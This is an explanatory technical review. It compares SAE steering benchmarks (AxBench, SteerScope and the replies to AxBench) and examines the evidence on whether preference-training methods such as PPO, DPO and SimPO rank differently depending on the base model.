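Because the ratings are whole numbers, the lowest score above zero that the formula can give is 1. SAEs averaged 0.165 in AxBench, so at most 16.5 percent of their responses scored above zero on all three ratings. The overall score is therefore closer to a count of acceptable responses than to a measure of how strongly a method steers.

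### What AxBench found

The table gives the average scores for the main methods, on a scale from 0 to 2. Wu and colleagues ran full fine-tuning, which retrains all of a model's weights, only on the smaller model.

| Method | How it works | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction to include the concept | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
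| LoReFT | Learns a small change to the activations | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the weights | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction from examples | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
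| SAE | Adds the direction of the feature with that description | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labels | Adds the direction of the feature that best detects the concept | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Adds the probe's weights as a direction | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

The gap between prompting and SAEs was wider on the larger model, where prompting improved a lot and SAEs hardly at all. SAEs were closer to difference in means than one would expect from the averages. Difference in means beat the SAE in 58.7 percent of concept-by-concept comparisons, with ties counted as half a win, and in only 52.2 percent at layer 31 of the 9B model.

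SAEs steered better than linear probes, although probes were far better at detecting the same concepts, with an average AUROC of 0.940 against 0.695. Choosing the SAE feature with the labelled examples raised its AUROC to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The disputes over SAE probes are therefore weak evidence about how well SAEs steer.

Tuning favoured SAEs over prompting and fine-tuning in this test, so it does not explain why SAEs did poorly. SAEs, like every other method with a strength setting, could use a different strength for each concept. Prompting and fine-tuning had no such setting and got no search for better settings.

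The descriptions are a more serious problem. The other methods all start from the description, which is mentioned in a prompt or used by GPT-4o mini to write training examples. An SAE feature exists before it is described, so if the description is wrong, the feature may steer strongly towards something else and score zero for the concept, while the other methods are unaffected. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores partly reflect the automatic descriptions, which tend to pick out particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Because AxBench tests a feature and its description together, a low score does not show which of them failed.

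AxBench also tests only how well methods add a concept, but safety teams often want to remove one. Wu and colleagues mention an earlier study in which SAEs gave the best available trade-off for stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern, in its code.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) blame the choice of features for the disagreement. Neuronpedia's description of a feature is based mainly on the texts that activate it, but a feature that detects a word in the input may have little influence on what the model writes next.

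They measure that influence with an output score. They compare the feature's direction with the model's vocabulary and list the 20 tokens it should promote most. They then give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turn the feature up strongly, and look at the predictions for the next token. For whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

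where $r$ is the token's rank among all possible next tokens, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $p$ is the token's probability. The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. A score near 1 means that the feature makes the model almost certain to write one of the expected tokens. The calculation takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor and needs no labelled data.

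One feature at layer 8 responded reliably to the word "primary" but had an output score near zero. Steering with it had no visible effect at moderate strengths and made the model repeat "school" at high strength. A feature at layer 22 had an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength produced a sentence about a girl with "her hair a mess". High output scores were mostly in the last third of the layers.

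Arad and colleagues then dropped the features with low output scores from the AxBench concepts for Gemma 2 9B. They report a nearly threefold improvement over the original SAE scores.

| Method and source of score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new test, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, new test, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
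| SAE, new test, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original AxBench score | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original AxBench score | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original AxBench score | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Much of the improvement appeared before Arad and colleagues removed any features. At layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 in their new test with all features included, which is three quarters of the total gain. At layer 20, the rise with all features included was a little under a third of the total gain. They suggest that they may have drawn different instructions, since the original ones were not public, or that scores from an AI judge are unstable.

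They also changed the judge to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To steer, they changed the feature's value inside the SAE and replaced the model's activations with the decoder's output, whereas AxBench adds the feature's direction directly to the activations. Perhaps most importantly, they averaged each rating over the five test instructions before taking the harmonic mean. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each response's ratings first and then averages across responses.

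The score can change a lot depending on whether the harmonic mean is taken before or after averaging across responses. Suppose a steered model gives two fluent responses. One is full of the concept but ignores the instruction, and the other follows the instruction but leaves out the concept. Under AxBench's rule, each response scores 0, so the average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and the harmonic mean of those is 1.2. On the same ratings, averaging first never gives a lower score than AxBench's rule, and gives a higher one whenever a method fails in different ways on different responses.

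Arad and colleagues took the scores for LoRA, ReFT-r1 and prompting from the AxBench paper instead of rerunning those methods. Their new SAE scores are therefore not comparable with those older scores, and the claim that filtered SAEs beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 is weak. The comparison between filtered and unfiltered features is sounder, because both come from the new test. The strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

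But even this gain comes from dropping concepts, not from steering any concept better. AxBench gives each concept one feature, so dropping a feature also drops its concept. The filtered score is an average over the remaining concepts, while the other methods' scores cover the whole list. A user who wants a dropped concept still has to use the weak feature or find another method, and the SAE still scores 0.293 and 0.387 over the full list. The filter could drop many concepts. When Arad and colleagues sampled features from every layer, a threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60 percent of them.

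The output score is still useful because it predicts, with little compute, which concepts an SAE can steer. If several features match a concept, using the one with the highest score could also improve steering. A fair test of this would keep all the concepts and rerun the other methods under the same scoring.

### Starting from topics that a feature fits

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with the topic tags that users give their questions on Stack Exchange. They took posts from 11 forums, on subjects such as law, cooking and sports. For each SAE feature, they measured the share of tokens in each post on which the feature was active, and checked how well this predicted each tag. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag from each forum. The topics included dinosaurs, alcohol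 and Formula 1.

On several of the forums, the chosen features at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better overall. Layer 17 and four of the forums weren't used to tune the procedure, so the improvement is unlikely to come from fitting the settings to the test.

In the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues plot how the steering strengths chosen for different concepts varied, which conflicts with Jørgensen and Hansen's complaint that AxBench used one strength for all features. Their own results also suggest that strength was not the main problem. When they steered with 100 random features and kept the Neuronpedia descriptions, their scores were largely consistent with AxBench's.

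How the feature is applied does not explain the gain either. Jørgensen and Hansen hold the feature at a fixed value, as Anthropic did with its Golden Gate Bridge feature. Wu and colleagues had tried this too, and it averaged 0.088, while adding the feature's direction averaged 0.165. Filtering by output score made only a modest difference.

The remaining explanation is the choice of features and topics. The features Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones even under their old Neuronpedia descriptions, so the procedure found better features as well as better descriptions. AxBench had also used labelled data to choose features, without success, but it fixed the concept first and then looked for a matching feature. Jørgensen and Hansen searched over features and topics together and kept the best matches, so topics with no good feature were never tested.

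Some of these topics may also be easier for any method. Prompting improved on them too, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is clearer than a long, automatically generated description. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting but took LoRA's score from AxBench, which trained it on different concepts. LoRA might also improve if retrained on the Stack Exchange topics, so the claim that SAEs come close to LoRA is still uncertain.

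The procedure also needs at least 50 tagged posts per topic, plus other posts for comparison. The supervised methods in AxBench needed 144 synthetic examples per concept, which cost less than one US cent to generate. A developer who already knows which concept to add can therefore get labelled data easily. SAEs make more sense when the developer does not know what to look for.

Jørgensen and Hansen are more positive about the ratings for the concept alone, where their features scored nearly as well as prompting. Most of the remaining gap in the overall score must therefore come from fluency and following instructions. They describe steering as "controlled damage" and do not recommend it for products. They think it is useful for checking what a feature represents, since a feature that makes the model write about dinosaurs probably represents dinosaurs. This conclusion is compatible with AxBench,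 which is about how best to control a model.

The judge may have missed some successes. When a model steered with a "spain" feature put a Spanish comment and "Hola mundo" into code, the judge gave it zero for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also ran a small trial with Danish students, who tended to rate some aspects more generously than the judge did. They found no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

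The same procedure did not steer well with Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of SAEs, so the result may not extend to other base models. It is unclear whether the model or the SAEs caused the poor steering.

### Steering with many features at once

AxBench and both replies steer with a single feature, but an SAE can split a concept across several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tested methods that combine many features. These methods take pairs of good and bad responses, find the features that differ between them, and add up the directions of those features. The simplest baseline is a version of difference in means, which beat SAEs in AxBench.

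This time the SAE methods usually did better. With Llama 2 7B, the simple baseline succeeded at making text more positive or negative 45 percent of the time, and four SAE methods succeeded 45 to 66 percent of the time. The SAE methods also did better at reducing toxic language, and at both tasks with Gemma 2 2B. In the third task, a text conflicted with what the model had learned in training, and the ranking depended on the base model. With Llama, the SAE methods scored 68 to 70 percent and the baseline scored 64 percent. With Gemma, the SAE methods scored 58 to 60 percent and the baseline scored 60 percent, but that gap is smaller than the variation between seeds, so it may be chance.

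Liu and colleagues improved most of these results further by adding features whose directions were similar to those already chosen. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 4.5 percentage points. This suggests that tests of single features can underrate SAEs when a concept is spread over several features.

In AxBench, the SAE method relied on an automatic description, while difference in means learned from examples. The later study gave both methods the same examples and used the SAE to select which parts of the difference to keep. The reversal therefore does not show that AxBench was wrong about difference in means. Liu and colleagues did not compare their methods with prompting, so they did not test AxBench's main finding.

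### Trade-off curves and single operating points

All steering methods face a trade-off. In AxBench, turning up the strength always made responses less relevant to the instruction, while the concept usually became more prominent, at least up to a point. A benchmark that reports each method at one strength shows a single operating point on what is really a curve. Two methods can change places along their curves, as in this example with invented numbers:

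| Concept score reached | Side effects of method A | Side effects of method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

A is better for a mild effect and B for a strong one, so A would rank higher in a benchmark that tests both at a concept score of 0.5, and B would rank higher at 1.5. A benchmark might also test each method at its own best strength, comparing A at 1.0 with B at 1.5. B would then have a stronger effect but larger side effects, and the ranking would depend on how the metric weighs the two. With the whole curves, readers can choose the method that suits the strength they need.

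Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, draw such curves for 23 methods. Their benchmark, SteerScope, appeared in October 2026 and uses 15 metrics on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. One metric measures how strongly a response expresses the concept, 11 measure side effects, and three measure how well steering carries over to other languages and how much it depends on training data. The side-effect metrics include relevance and fluency, as in AxBench, along with knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. For each side-effect metric, Yang and colleagues compute how much worse the steered model does than the unsteered one, as a share of the metric's range, and then average the 11 results.

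On both models, no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing greater side effects. Yet one of them, A-PSR, beats prompting on AxBench's overall score. It is trained to imitate the effect of a prompt and acts at every layer, with a strength that varies from token to token. In English tests, A-PSR raised the overall score by 1.18 on the 9B model and 0.95 on the 2B model, compared with 1.03 and 0.84 for prompting.

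The two verdicts differ because AxBench's formula rewards A-PSR's stronger expression of the concept and counts only two kinds of side effect. In the English tests on the 9B model, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.41, compared with 1.08 for prompting, but it also lowered relevance by 0.20, compared with 0.04. When all 11 metrics are counted, A-PSR's average loss on the 9B model is 12 percent of the scale. Someone who needs a very strong effect may accept that loss. SteerScope shows that no steering method beats prompting on both concept expression and side effects, but it doesn't show that prompting is always the best choice.

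Different prompts also give different trade-offs between concept strength and relevance. SteerScope includes a cruder prompt that tells the model to include the concept even where it makes no sense. On the 9B model, this prompt raised the concept rating by 1.45, slightly more than A-PSR did, but lowered relevance by 0.51. A developer can thus get a stronger effect by rewording the prompt, but can't adjust it as finely as with a strength setting.

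Averaging 11 side effects equally is debatable, since a medical company may care much more about truthfulness than about mathematics. Yang and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by drawing a million random sets of weights for each model. When all sets of weights were equally likely, in more than 99.8 percent of cases no rival beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, the figure dropped to 89 percent for the 2B model and 92 percent for the 9B model. A developer who worries about only one or two side effects should therefore look at the curves for those side effects separately.

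The amount of training data can also reverse the ranking. A-PSR beat prompting on the overall score when it had 144 labelled examples per concept. When A-PSR had only 24, prompting, which needs none, led by 1.06 to 0.91 on the 9B model and by 0.79 to 0.63 on the 2B model.

SAEs again ranked near the bottom in SteerScope. In the English tests, they raised the overall score by 0.07 on the 2B model and 0.08 on the 9B model, compared with 0.22 and 0.35 for difference in means. But SteerScope does not test the improvements that the two replies to AxBench proposed. It uses features from the same Neuronpedia list, without filtering them by output score or using labels from Stack Exchange.

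SteerScope also uses one strength per method for all concepts when it computes the overall scores, as Jørgensen and Hansen wrongly said AxBench did. Using one strength may have lowered the SAEs' scores. In AxBench, which chose a strength for each concept, SAEs scored 0.15 and 0.19 at the same layer, about twice their gains in SteerScope, while difference in means did no worse in SteerScope than in AxBench. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two benchmarks used different training data and samples of concepts. Each point on the trade-off curves also applies one strength setting to every concept, so a method whose best strength varies widely between concepts will look worse there than it would if its strength were tuned for each concept.

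Most of the methods in SteerScope act only at layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the 2B model but only halfway through the 9B model. Yang and colleagues chose this layer because developers had trained three of the learned methods there. Features with high output scores mostly occur in later layers, so layer 20 may be a poor place to steer the 9B model with an SAE.

The judge is the same as in AxBench, and its ratings are noisy. Yang and colleagues cite a check from the AxBench project in which five people rated 30 steered responses. The judge's ratings correlated with the people's at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between one person and another. That level of agreement is enough to trust a large gap, such as the one between prompting and SAEs, but detecting small differences between methods requires many more responses or a more reliable measure.

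## Does the best preference-training method depend on the base model?

Developers use preference training to make lasting changes to a model, which prompting and steering cannot do, and they can choose among dozens of algorithms. Studies suggest that the base model has a large effect on how much a method helps, but its effect on which method works best is less certain. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) concludes that the best choice depends on the size of the base model. Of the five methods compared, SimPO did worst on a small model and best on a larger one from the same family. If that held in general, labs could not use cheap tests on small models to choose a method for large ones. However, most of SimPO's rise disappears when the answers are marked more leniently, and Li ran SimPO with a setting far outside the range its inventors recommend.

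### How PPO works

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the oldest of the three algorithms that matter most here. It normally starts from a model that developers have already trained to imitate good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A fixed copy of this model serves as the reference model. The probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $\pi(y \mid x)$, and the reference model's probability is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$.

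From pairs of answers in which a judge preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, researchers train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$. Its training makes this quantity as small as possible on average:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that a linear probe uses to turn a total into a probability. The formula assumes that the chance of a judge preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. For example, a judge has an 88 percent chance of preferring an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other.

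Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes its own answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the model could learn to give strange answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model. PPO is slow and takes a lot of compute because the model has to keep generating new answers during training.

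### How DPO and SimPO avoid the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can pursue the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They began with a known result. For any reward $r$, the model that best meets PPO's goal is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

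This is the reference model with high-reward answers made more likely. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The formula for training a reward model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels out. What remains for each answer is its gain in log-probability since training began:

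$$g(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The DPO loss compares the gains of the two answers, and training makes it as small as possible on average over the pairs:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42. After some training, these become −36 and −44. The preferred answer has gained 4 and the rejected one has lost 2, a difference of 6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.6) = 0.44$, down from 0.69 at the start.

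SimPO drops the reference model as well. When a model writes text, it uses only its own probabilities, and Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, wanted training to use nearly the same quantity. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

$|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so SimPO compares average log-probabilities per token. The target margin $\gamma$ sets how far the preferred answer's score should exceed the other's. Dividing by length matters because longer answers have lower total log-probabilities. When Meng and colleagues removed this division, the model wrote long, repetitive text.

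DPO and SimPO can rank the same pair of answers differently. If the preferred answer in the example has 60 tokens and the rejected one has 80, their average log-probabilities per token are −0.60 and −0.55. DPO has made progress on this pair, but the rejected answer still scores higher by SimPO's measure. Meng and colleagues found this mismatch in almost half of the training pairs that DPO had ranked correctly by its own measure.

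"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" compared SimPO with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pretrained and chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to everyday instructions, SimPO beat DPO in all four comparisons. Its margin was 3.8 to 6.4 percentage points after a correction for answer length.

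### The dispute over PPO and DPO

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO, with little tuning, did at least as well as PPO at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and answering single questions. Their models had up to 6 billion parameters. DPO soon did well in academic benchmarks, but the best-known commercial chatbots relied on PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to explain this discrepancy in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* and concluded that PPO is better when well tuned.

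Their programming tests show how much the tuning matters. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 38.6 percent of introductory problems after SFT. PPO with ordinary settings cut this to 18.0 percent. Three changes raised it to 44.4 percent: putting the training signal on a common scale, using larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model toward the model being trained. Anyone who tested only the ordinary settings would have concluded that PPO damages models. The gain also depended on the base model. With the 7-billion-parameter version, tuned PPO solved 29.4 percent, slightly less than the 30.0 percent for SFT.

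Xu and colleagues also found that DPO can train a model to favour answers nobody has judged. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and people have compared only the first two and prefer the first. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the model never gives the second answer, even if it gives the third, which could be harmful, 90 percent of the time. PPO is less likely to do this because it scores the model's own answers and penalises those that the reference model would rarely give.

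On safety data, DPO's result depended heavily on the starting model. Xu and colleagues made one starting model by training Llama 2 7B on general instructions. They made a second by training the first further on safe answers from the same collection as the preference pairs. They used separate models to evaluate the results and measured helpfulness relative to an existing safety-trained model.

| Method | Starting model | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
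|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | General instructions | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO | Also safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| DPO | General instructions | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO | Also safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO, without pairs of two unsafe answers | Also safe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| DPO, also without pairs of two safe answers | Also safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO, four rounds on newly written answers | Also safe answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |

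PPO's safety lead over plain DPO shrank from 44 points to 28 with the second starting model. Four rounds of DPO closed the gap, but each round trained on new answers from the model, ranked by a reward model. Much of PPO's safety advantage therefore seems to come from training on new, scored answers, which DPO can use too. PPO still produced much more helpful answers.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, separated the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, and trained it with DPO on 14 preference datasets. The resulting models' average benchmark scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. On five of the datasets they also trained with PPO, which scored only 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. A developer who had to choose between better data and a better algorithm would probably have gained more from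 better data.

PPO's average lead on the safety tests was larger, at 2.3 points, but nearly all of it came from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the public. Those voters seem to have often favored unsafe answers. Training on this dataset lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, DPO was ahead by an average of 0.2 points. PPO reduced safety less when the safety data was bad, but this doesn't show that it teaches safety better from good data.

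The 2023 and 2024 claims conflict less than they seem to. Rafailov and colleagues tested smaller models on fairly easy tasks, whereas in the later work PPO beat DPO most clearly on programming and with data poorly suited to DPO. The claim that DPO needs little tuning has held up less well.

### What happened when all direct methods got the same tuning

DPO inspired many other methods that learn directly from preference pairs, and papers proposing a new one tend to report that it performs best. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared eight of these methods under equal conditions in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. Two of them, ORPO and ASFT, originally combined SFT and preference training in one stage and had no $\beta$. The researchers gave these two a separate SFT stage and added a $\beta$ that scales the model's scores, so all eight had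 the same stages and the same tunable parameter.

The separate stage alone raised ORPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8 to 24.1 percent with Llama 3.1 8B, slightly above DPO's 23.4 in the same test. Tuning $\beta$ in the team's main setup with this model added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. Comparing the original versions would have made ORPO look much worse than DPO, largely because of how its inventors arranged the training.

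The team then tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each method, usually with several learning rates. On summarising Reddit posts with Llama 3.2 3B, seven of the eight methods won 90 to 93 percent of comparisons with a reference summary, and ASFT won 87 percent. No method clearly won on general instructions with the same base model either. But with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the methods split into two groups.

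DPO, SimPO, ORPO and IPO are pairwise methods, whose losses depend on the gap between the two answers. The other four are pointwise, and push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected one's down separately. Pairwise methods generally did better with the two larger models. The same pattern appeared on mathematics with Qwen 2.5 14B but not with Qwen 2.5 7B. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods waste some of a model's capacity on shifting the scores of answers it already ranks correctly. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones neither kind of method works well, so the waste affects results mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. If they are right, the best kind of method depends on how hard the task is for the base model, not on size alone.

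No pairwise method won consistently. With Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO scored 21.5 percent and DPO 19.0 percent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical questions, but the margins of error were about 2 points either way. Meng and colleagues had found SimPO leading by 7.5 points on the same benchmark, with a pretrained Llama 3 8B and the same training data.

DPO's settings may explain part of the difference. In the SimPO paper, Meng and colleagues tuned their baselines with unusual care, but the lowest $\beta$ they tried for DPO was 0.01. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO worked best at 0.003 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 with Mistral 7B. The two teams' models and procedures differed, so this is not proof, but DPO's best setting was probably below the range Meng and colleagues searched.

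### Li's ranking reversal

Li's March 2026 study tested eight algorithms in about 240 training runs, using the chat versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B). The algorithms were SFT, DPO, SimPO, IPO, KTO (which learns from answers individually labelled good or bad), and three versions of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a prompt against each other. Li used one codebase and, as far as possible, the same settings, so that the direct methods would differ only in their loss.

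The main test was GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions in school mathematics. At 1.5B, the best version of GRPO scored 58.0 percent, SFT 54.4, DPO 49.1 and SimPO 38.7. At 7B, SimPO scored 85.8 percent, DPO 83.9 and SFT 76.4. Li did not run GRPO at 3B or 7B because GRPO needed more GPUs, so the claim of a complete reversal covers only SFT and the four direct methods.

The reversal depends on how Li marked the answers. Strict marking accepts a number only in the expected format, while flexible marking also accepts one elsewhere in the text. The next table gives both sets of scores from the original runs. Its strict scores at 1.5B differ from those above, which are averages of later runs.

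| Method | 1.5B strict | 1.5B flexible | 3B strict | 3B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | – | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | – | – | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

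Under flexible marking, SimPO rises only from fifth place at 1.5B to fourth at 7B, where DPO leads it by 4 points. SFT still falls from first to last, so some of the reversal remains, but it is more between imitation and preference training than between different preference losses.

For the 3B model, SFT and DPO raised the score under strict marking, but every method shown lowered it substantially under flexible marking. The untrained model scored 10.7 percent under strict marking and 62.9 percent under flexible marking, so it could evidently solve most of the problems but rarely wrote the answers in the required format. A score that depends this much on the marking rule mostly measures formatting, so the 3B results are weak evidence of how well the methods teach mathematics.

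SimPO's higher strict score at 7B seems more likely to come from extra text after the answer than from excellent formatting, as Li suggests. Flexible marking of this test usually takes the last number in a response, so a model that gives the right answer in the right format and then keeps writing can pass the strict test and fail the flexible one. A user might find the extra text annoying but would still get the right answer.

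Chance could also explain some of the differences at 7B. A bug gave runs with different seeds the same data order, so they produced identical models. Li found the bug and repeated runs at 1.5B and 3B but not at 7B, so each method has only one effective run at 7B. SimPO's strict lead over DPO there is 2.0 points. The limited number of questions alone gives that difference a standard error of about 1.4 points if we treat the two tests as independent, and two corrected DPO runs at 3B differed by 4 points. SimPO's 9.4-point lead over SFT is much harder to attribute to chance.

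The 7B runs also differed in using LoRA, while the main runs at smaller sizes retrained the whole model. Li compared the two approaches at 3B, found little difference, and concluded that size caused the reversal. But that comparison relied on strict marking at the size where formatting distorted the scores most, and nobody ran full training at 7B. LoRA may therefore still affect the methods differently in the larger model.

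Any method's advantage was also largely limited to the task used in training. At 1.5B, the five methods Li compared on a harder mathematics test differed by only 0.54 points, compared with 19.3 on GSM8K. Li reports that their ranking changed again, but a gap that small is within the error of a single score, so the new order is very weak evidence about which method is better. On general reasoning tests, no method moved the average by more than 0.3 points.

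Li's other main result comes from comparing DPO with 19 variants of its loss at 1.5B parameters, with five runs of each method. No variant scored statistically significantly higher than DPO, and only SimPO scored significantly lower, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that developers can safely use ordinary DPO.

The test was too weak to support such a broad conclusion. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about one of the 19 comparisons would look significant by luck alone, so Li required a p-value below 0.0026. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO, but its p-value was 0.013. Given how much the runs varied, it would have needed a lead of roughly 6 points to meet the threshold. It is also unclear how many of the five runs were independent, since 12 of the 20 versions finished training with identical losses in all five. The result is good reason to doubt claims of large gains from a new loss function, but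 it cannot rule out gains of several points.

### Why identical settings are not equal tuning

Li ran both DPO and SimPO at $\beta = 0.1$, but the two settings aren't equivalent. In DPO, $\beta$ multiplies a total over all the tokens in an answer, while in SimPO it multiplies an average per token. For a 100-token answer, the total is 100 times the average, so DPO's 0.1 corresponds to about 10 on SimPO's scale (ignoring the reference model). By that measure, Li's SimPO gave the preference data about a hundredth of the weight that DPO did.

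Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5 for SimPO. They also mention that a $\beta$ of 10 sometimes worked better. Li writes that the DPO variants used their published defaults, but the study lists a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 for SimPO.

The ratio $\gamma / \beta$ matters more than either number alone, because the model reaches the target margin when the preferred answer's average log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by that amount. With Li's settings the ratio is 5, so the preferred answer's tokens would have to be about 148 times as likely as the rejected answer's, comparing geometric means. Meng and colleagues used $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ for the pretrained Llama 3 8B, which gives a ratio of 0.5, or tokens about 1.6 times as likely.

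An unreachable margin changes which pairs the model learns from. The training signal from each pair is proportional to $1 - \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the quantity inside SimPO's $\sigma$. For example, the two answers in one pair might score equally, while the preferred answer in another already leads by 1.

| Settings | Signal when level | Signal with a lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Li: $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.62 | 0.60 |
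| Meng and colleagues: $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The recommended settings make training give little weight to pairs the model has already learned, while Li's settings weight all pairs almost equally. This could well explain SimPO's poor scores on the small models, although nobody has rerun Li's tests with a larger $\beta$.

Gorbatovski and colleagues did tune both methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, using the pretrained version and different mathematics data. The best $\beta$ was 0.1 for DPO and 20 for SimPO. SimPO did worse at 0.1, and its optimum may be above 20, the highest value they tried. Tuned DPO scored 83.0 percent on GSM8K and tuned SimPO 78.9. This agrees with Li's 7B results under flexible marking, where DPO also led by 4 points, and makes it less likely that SimPO's first place under strict marking holds for 7B models in general.

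Other shared settings can favour one method in the same way. Meng and colleagues found that the learning rate strongly affected the scores and that the best rate differed between methods, but Li used $10^{-6}$ for every method. Li also used batches of 8 prompts, while Meng and colleagues had settled on 128.

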